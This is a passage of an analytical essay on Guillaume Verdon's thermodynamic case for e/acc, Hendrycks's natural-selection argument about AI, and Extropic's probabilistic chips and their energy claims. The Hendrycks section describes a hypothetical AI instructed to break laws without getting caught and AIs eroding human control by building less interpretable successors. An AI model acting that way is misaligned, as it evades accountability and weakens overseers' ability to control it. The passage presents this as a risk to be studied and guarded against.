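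Verdon also has other reasons. He told Fridman that we have a responsibility to the additional people a larger civilization could support, that consciousness is precious, and that people cooperate more when there is more to share. These are ordinary moral arguments, and many effective altruists would accept the one about future people. In these arguments, energy use is a means to something else. Someone who cares about future people should want to slow down whenever growth puts them at risk, and we can't tell from the thermodynamics when that is.

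If physics favours growth anyway, it is unclear why anyone needs to promote it. In a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Verdon said, "You don't actually have the power to stop progress", but he also warned that panicking and shutting everything down would lead to a bad future. The two claims are consistent if the tendency to grow is only statistical, so that civilizations usually grow but ours might not. That would give people a reason to act, but growth would no longer be comparable to gravity, which acts whether or not anyone supports it.

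His other answer is "hyperstition", the idea that believing in a future makes it more likely. This does happen, as when a bank fails because its depositors expect it to, or when investors pay to develop a technology because they expect it to succeed. Verdon compares people obsessed with AI doom to someone who keeps studying dangerous viruses and ends up creating one that leaks from a lab. But in that example the harm comes from making the virus. Worry can also prevent harm, as it has in aviation, where investigators study crashes so that they don't happen again. Verdon partly accepts this. He replied that "anxiety is good" when Fridman suggested that fear of disaster might motivate people to build safer AI.

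He is less consistent about prediction. He refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone, because the world is too chaotic, but he thinks the laws of physics imply that civilization will tend to grow. Statistical laws can hold in chaotic systems. The pressure of a gas is steady, even though nobody can predict where a molecule will go, because it averages over an enormous number of molecules. But there is no comparable average for the future of a single civilization.

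### Hendrycks's opposite conclusion

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks also applies evolution to technology, and expects the outcome to be bad for people. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. He argues that AIs meet these conditions because developers copy successful designs and drop the rest. Competition between companies and between armies then rewards whichever AIs get results.

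Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its own AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and others will copy it. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help AIs spread in ways that harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, gives the example of AIs that reduce human control by helping to develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. It isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs if less altruistic ones outcompete them.

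Fridman put this argument to Verdon, who agreed that AI is evolving but thought the market would steer it well. People pay to run AIs that are useful to them, he said, and this selects for helpful ones, much as people turned wolves into dogs. He also wants those who deploy an AI to be liable for what it does, which would make customers avoid unreliable products.

This is a fair point about AIs whose faults the buyer notices and suffers from. It works less well for Hendrycks's lawbreaking AI, which is useful to its owner and harms somebody else. Liability helps only if someone finds out, and this AI's advantage is that it doesn't get caught. The comparison with dogs is weak for a similar reason, because people controlled which dogs bred, whereas Hendrycks expects AIs to take over much of the work of designing their successors. Verdon also moves away from physics here, since he now measures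 fitness by usefulness to customers instead of dissipated heat.

By 2026 Verdon's forecast had some of Hendrycks's pessimism. He said on Manifold that humans who stay biological and unchanging will "progressively become low fitness and die out", though they could also alter their genes or merge with machines. He was at peace with all of these paths. The two therefore seem to disagree less about whether selection threatens humans as they are now than about whether to resist it. Hendrycks wants to resist it by designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation, while Verdon wants to spread AI capabilities widely so that nobody can dominate everyone else.

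### Energy, happiness and order

Verdon describes effective altruists as trying to maximize "hedons", or units of happiness. He argues that nobody can measure hedons objectively, and that maximizing them leads to absurd results, such as people wired up to feel bliss while accomplishing nothing. He prefers energy because governments can't print it like money, and because "a joule is a joule wherever you go in the universe".

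Energy use is easier to measure than happiness, but it is no harder to game. A government could raise its score by running electric heaters in a desert. A household that replaces a 60-watt bulb with a 9-watt LED gets the same light but lowers its contribution by 85%. Two civilizations that each use 2 × 10¹³ watts have the same rating on Kardashev's measure, even if one gets five times as much done because it turns half of that power into useful light, motion and computation while the other turns only a tenth.

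Verdon partly recognizes this. He told The Atlas Society that he wants civilization to get more value out of each unit of energy, which he expects to increase the demand for energy. But that makes value a separate quantity, which joules don't measure. The notes contain a similar slip, in which matter converts free energy to "more entropy" in one bullet point and civilization converts it to "utility" in another. These are different goals, even though a living thing does both.

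A forest fire illustrates the difference between the rate of entropy production and the total. Suppose a hectare of forest contains 200 tonnes of dry wood, which would release about 3.6 × 10¹² joules. A fire might release that energy in a day, while rot would take decades. Both would produce about the same total entropy, but the fire would produce it at least 10,000 times faster. Someone who valued rapid entropy production would therefore prefer the fire, while someone who valued only the total from the wood would have little reason to prefer either.

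Burnt ground goes on capturing sunlight for centuries, just as a living forest does, and an asphalt car park turns about as much sunlight into heat as the trees did. Verdon therefore couldn't defend the forest by replying that it keeps capturing sunlight. The forest is better than the car park because of its organization. Verdon evidently cares about this, because he calls life and consciousness precious, and he said on Manifold that he is trying to maximize "the coherence time of civilization", meaning how long it lasts. On that view, order is the goal, and producing entropy is an unavoidable side effect of maintaining it.

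### The Kardashev numbers

A Type I civilization uses as much power as its planet receives from its star, which for Earth is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. A Type II civilization uses the star's whole output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun, and a Type III civilization uses a galaxy's. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. Han and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to about two centuries of approximate data, and it gives a slightly lower figure of 1.6 × 10¹³ watts for 2026.

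Either way, humanity is at about 0.01% of Type I. In 2025 Verdon put it at "barely 1%" and specified that he did not mean the logarithmic scale, so his figure was nearly a hundred times too high. On Carl Sagan's logarithmic version of the scale, (log₁₀P − 6)/10 with P in watts, humanity rates 0.73, which makes Type I sound much closer than it is.

Power use would have to grow about 8,500-fold to reach Type I. At 2% a year this takes ln 8,500 / ln 1.02, or about 460 years, compared with about 230 if Verdon's figure were right. Type II would take nearly 1,100 years more. Han and colleagues' curve, which rises by about 1.5% a year, reaches Type I around 2600 and Type II around 4100. This doesn't match their text, which gives 200 to 500 years for the first step and 3,000 to 10,000 for the second. All these dates deserve little weight because they assume that one growth rate will hold for centuries.

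Heat would become a problem on the way. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If a Type I civilization on Earth got its power from nuclear fission, which an early e/acc post recommends for the short term, Earth would have to radiate about 2.4 times as much heat as it does now. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the average surface temperature would go from about 15 °C to over 80 °C.

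A Type I civilization would have to move most of its industry into space or live on sunlight. Rock, water and leaves already turn most of the sunlight that reaches Earth into heat, so a civilization that captured it first would add little to the planet's entropy production. Even if matter did tend to maximize dissipation, that would therefore be a poor reason to expect a civilization to reach Type I by capturing sunlight. Type II would be more plausible on those grounds, because most of the Sun's light now escapes into space without hitting anything.

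## How the worldview connects to Extropic's chips

Verdon sees e/acc and Extropic as two applications of the same physics. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said thermodynamics had guided both his device design and his attempts to understand the world, and called this "a synergy between my two identities".

### From quantum computing to thermal noise

Verdon started out as a theoretical physicist studying black holes, then spent about eight years on quantum computing, where noise is the main obstacle. A quantum computer works only while almost nothing disturbs its quantum state, so it needs a lot of extra hardware to detect and correct errors. Verdon compares error correction to a refrigerator that pumps out entropy. If the components aren't good enough, error correction adds more errors than it removes, and making the machine bigger makes it worse. He told Fridman that he was optimistic about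 the field over 10 to 15 years, but later told The Atlas Society that this was too long for his "impatient self". He compared quantum computing to nuclear fusion, and his new approach to fission, which already works.

Ordinary chips also use energy to overcome noise, running at voltages high enough that thermal jostling almost never flips a bit. But generative AI needs randomness. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random. Verdon's idea was to use the noise in the transistors to make that random choice.

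He told Fridman in 2023 that he had the idea for the computer about eight years earlier, around 2015, well before e/acc. If he remembers correctly, the idea did not come from e/acc, though an interest in thermodynamics may have led to both.

### From the techno-capital machine to watts

Extropic's first announcement read like an e/acc manifesto. In December 2023, Extropic (2023) presented its $14.1 million seed round as a "transmission from the future" and a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine", e/acc's term for technology and markets working together. It described its supercomputer as "assembling itself from the future", which applies the idea of hyperstition to a start-up. It also said its designers drew inspiration from how life, "driven by thermodynamics and self-organization, always finds a way". Verdon told Fridman that the company hadn't planned to announce anything yet,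 but the article that revealed he was Beff Jezos had forced it to. His sudden fame may explain some of the tone.

By October 2025, Extropic was stating its mission more plainly. Its *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) describes the mission as removing "the energy constraints that currently limit AI scaling". The 2026 pages base their case mostly on electricity. The home page, *Thermodynamic Computing*, promises hardware that is "radically more energy efficient than GPUs", the graphics processing units that run most AI. *From One to One Billion* (2026), which introduced the Z1 chip, opens with a "looming energy wall" and argues that land and power for data centres are getting harder to secure.

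The company still uses some of the old language, as when it invites developers to join a "rebellion". But nothing on these pages depends on the universe favouring growth, and an engineer who had never heard of e/acc could accept the whole argument. Verdon was still defending the worldview in interviews in 2025 and 2026, but the company now has to persuade customers and officials, who care more about power bills than about his philosophy.

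### What the chips need from physics

A p-bit is a circuit whose output voltage wanders randomly between two levels, which stand for +1 and −1. A control voltage sets how much time it spends at each. If the two states have energies of −h and +h, in units of kT, the Boltzmann distribution makes +1 more likely than −1 by a factor of exp(2h), so

P(+1) = 1/(1 + exp(−2h)).

A p-bit with a bias h of 0 acts like a fair coin. Raising h to 1 raises the odds of +1 to e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88.

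In a network, each p-bit's bias depends on its neighbours. Suppose two p-bits have no bias of their own, but each adds 1 to the other's bias when it is +1 and subtracts 1 when it is −1. Whichever one updates next will match the other with probability 0.88, so in the long run they agree 88% of the time. Their states follow the Boltzmann distribution for a pair whose energy is 2kT lower when they agree.

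Larger networks work the same way. Training adjusts the biases and couplings until the low-energy patterns resemble the training data, such as pictures. The machine then produces new pictures by letting the network settle. But if pictures of dogs and aeroplanes sit in separate energy valleys, a network that starts among the dogs can take a very long time to produce an aeroplane. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) gets around this with a chain of simpler networks, each of which removes some of the noise from the previous one's output.

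None of this depends on England's theory of dissipative adaptation. That theory is about driven matter, whose state depends on its history, whereas Z1 draws samples from what Extropic calls "the thermal equilibrium state" of its network. The transistors consume power, so they aren't at equilibrium, but the designers have made their output follow the equilibrium rule, which physicists have known since the nineteenth century. Even if England's theory were wrong, an oscilloscope would still show a p-bit with a bias of 1 spending 88% of its time at +1.

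Other groups build p-bits without the philosophy. Kerem Çamsarı, who helped establish the p-bit concept, leads the project described in UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* and co-founded a company, Flucta. Tohoku University's *New Fully Digital Design Paves the Way for Scalable Probabilistic Computing* (2025) describes a version developed with UC Santa Barbara and the chipmaker TSMC.

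Commercial success would therefore show that Extropic had good circuits and algorithms. It would bring e/acc money and prestige, but it wouldn't be evidence that physics favours larger civilizations. Failure wouldn't be evidence against the worldview either, since the most likely causes would be better GPUs or developers who didn't want to rewrite their models.

### What Extropic has measured and what it has modelled

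Extropic's best-known figure, a 10,000-fold energy saving, comes from the paper by Jelinčič and colleagues. They built and tested the p-bit circuit. As they varied the input voltage, the circuit's probability of reading high followed the expected S-shaped curve, and its output stopped depending on its previous state after about 100 nanoseconds. They simulated the rest of the computer on GPUs and estimated its energy use from a physical model. The simulated machine generated small black-and-white pictures of clothing about as well as GPU-based models did, using an estimated 10,000 times less energy per picture. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reports that the researchers haven't worked out how to scale up to more complex data, because simply enlarging the networks or adding connections eventually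 makes them less effective.

Verdon has been less careful in his claims than his company. In an October 2025 post, Extropic wrote that its algorithm "could be" 10,000 times more efficient, based on simulations. Three months earlier, Verdon had told The Atlas Society that Extropic already had a computer between 1,000 and 10,000 times more efficient on probabilistic algorithms. He also expected to launch a chip with a million p-bits in 2026. Extropic's Z1 chip has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbours, and should use less than one watt. Extropic had finished the design for manufacture by summer 2026 and plans early access in 2027.

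*Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026), a paper by Extropic's own researchers on translating programs for the hardware, says that its demonstrations are not an end-to-end test of energy efficiency. It also says that readers should keep simulations, projections and physical measurements apart.

Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) applies Z1 to a small language model resembling a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, and advertises energy savings of over 100-fold. This is also a projection, for which Extropic modelled a system in which Z1 chips share the work with an FPGA, a reprogrammable conventional chip. It estimated that the system would use 0.29 microjoules per token (a word or part of one). An Nvidia H100 GPU would use 139 times as much if it ran at 10% of its peak speed, 28 times at 50%, and 14 times at 100%. Extropic says large language models typically reach about 40%, which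 would make the saving about 35-fold, although GPUs do worse on very sparse models. In another respect, the comparison favours Nvidia, because it assumes that the H100 needs 0.18 picojoules per operation at its peak, while Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies about 0.7 for 16-bit arithmetic.

More importantly, these ratios leave out the final step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. When the FPGA does this too, the total rises from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules, so the advertised saving applies to about 0.2% of the energy needed for a complete token. A GPU would also have to do this step, and if it used as much energy on it as the FPGA, the overall saving would be only about 1.3-fold, even with the H100 at 10% of its peak. Extropic suggests that other chips could handle this step, and expects that hardware designed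 for such models could reach savings of up to 1,000-fold.

On 29 July 2026 the US Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven companies, including Extropic, which could receive up to $75 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The department must still do further checks and approve any award, and would take a minority stake without control. Extropic (2026) describes the letter as non-binding, with funding subject to milestones. The money would help get the first Z1 clusters running and produce a successor, Z1.5, at an American foundry. The deal is a little at odds with Verdon's politics, since a year earlier he had called it "very risky" for AI companies to merge with government, though a minority stake in a chip designer is far less than a merger.

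### Efficiency, ownership and the demand for energy

One link Verdon draws between the chips and e/acc's goals is political. He wants people to own their AIs instead of renting them from a few large companies, and he told The Atlas Society that Extropic is solving the hardest part of this by packing more intelligence into small, efficient hardware. Better chips would let individuals run better models at home. But large companies can buy efficient chips too, so the gap between them and everyone else may not shrink. Extropic plans to build both a stick with about 500,000 p-bits and a cluster with a billion, 2,000 times as many.

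The other link is to the Kardashev scale. Verdon expects greater efficiency to increase demand for energy, which would speed up the climb. He calls the technology "a sort of steam engine for intelligence", and this argument about efficiency began with steam engines. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal because they made steam power worthwhile in more places. Economists call growth in use that offsets the savings from efficiency a rebound effect. When that growth is large enough to raise total energy use, they call it the Jevons paradox.

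In its 2023 announcement, Extropic predicted something close to the opposite. It imagined a computer so efficient that it would spread generative AI while "circumventing the need to massively scale energy production". Which prediction is right depends largely on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. Suppose electricity is the only cost of an AI service, and a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the price by 90%. Energy use would triple if people then used the service 30 times as much, but fall by 70% if they used it only three times as much.

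But electricity is only part of the cost. If it is a tenth, with chips, buildings and staff making up the rest, even a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency lowers the price by just under 10%. Total energy use would then rise only if that discount increased the amount of computing more than 10,000-fold. Verdon's argument therefore works only if the chips are also much cheaper to buy for the same work. They might be, since Extropic says they need far fewer transistors and can be made with older manufacturing processes.

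The argument changes if power limits AI, as Extropic maintains. A data centre that already uses all the electricity it can get would use the same amount with more efficient chips, but produce more. Total energy use would rise only if the extra output made it worth building more power stations.

The evidence on AI so far is suggestive at best. According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. Demand for power has still risen, and Jelinčič and colleagues cite a projection that AI data centres could use around 10% of all energy produced in the US by 2030. Jevons would have expected this pattern, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise in demand, because AI also became much more useful over the same period.

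Data on individual queries suggest that rebound would likely come through longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* puts a typical GPT-4o query at 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of an older estimate, partly because models and hardware had improved and partly because the older estimate assumed too many tokens. When answers take less energy, it becomes more practical for models to reason at greater length. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that long reasoning queries use over ten times as much energy as ordinary ones, so total use can more than double if they make up 10% of requests. The same study expects efficiency improvements to cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20. If longer reasoning doubled energy use, the number of queries would still have to grow about fourfold to cancel an eightfold cut.

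It could easily grow by more than that if AIs take over a large share of paid work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* explores this possibility. So Verdon is probably right that AI will use more energy, but it is much less clear that efficient chips will be the reason.

Extropic's newer measure of success also fits poorly with the Kardashev scale, which doesn't account for efficiency. In its July 2026 release, Extropic says that a nation's strength will depend on the watts it generates multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. By that measure, a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency counts as much as a 10,000-fold increase in power.

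### The Landauer limit and the speed of learning

Verdon also uses thermodynamics to argue that there is a limit to how fast AI can improve. In June 2026 he reportedly claimed that the rate of learning is "bound by thermodynamics". He made the argument more fully to Fridman in 2023, in reply to people who expect AI to master nanotechnology soon after it reaches human level. He said that acquiring enough information to predict and control the world takes a minimum amount of resources, "computationally, and thermodynamically", and that this "keeps things in check".

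In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, because resetting a random bit to 0 moves its entropy, k ln 2, into the surroundings. A machine that keeps learning with a limited memory has to overwrite old data, so it has to release this heat. The limit applies only to erasure, however, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid most erasure by running its steps reversibly.

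Today's hardware is far from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Epoch AI's figure for the H100 implies about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, around 250 million times that limit. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, the H100 would be using about 250,000 times the minimum, and closing that gap would take about 37 years if efficiency improved by 40% a year. Progress could stall sooner, because erasing bits quickly and reliably takes more energy than Landauer's minimum. Extropic puts Z1's energy use at 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per sample, still more than four million times the one-bit limit. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) describes the gap between current AI and the thermodynamic limit as nine orders of magnitude.

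The minimum energy needed to erase data is also tiny. Erasing a quadrillion bits, or 125 terabytes, would take about three microjoules at the limit, enough to lift a mosquito about 12 centimetres. Electricity supply may well slow AI down in the next few years, but because of how engineers build chips and power grids, not because of this limit. Extropic itself says that most of the energy in a GPU goes into charging the wires that move data.

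In the same answer, Verdon made the better point that using AI to engineer matter, which he had done for nearly a decade, takes many samples, either from nature or from accurate and expensive simulations. Testing a battery designed by an AI can still require charging and discharging cells for months, however little energy the AI's computation uses. Such delays could slow progress considerably in materials science and medicine. They matter much less in mathematics and programming, where an AI can check most of its work on a computer.
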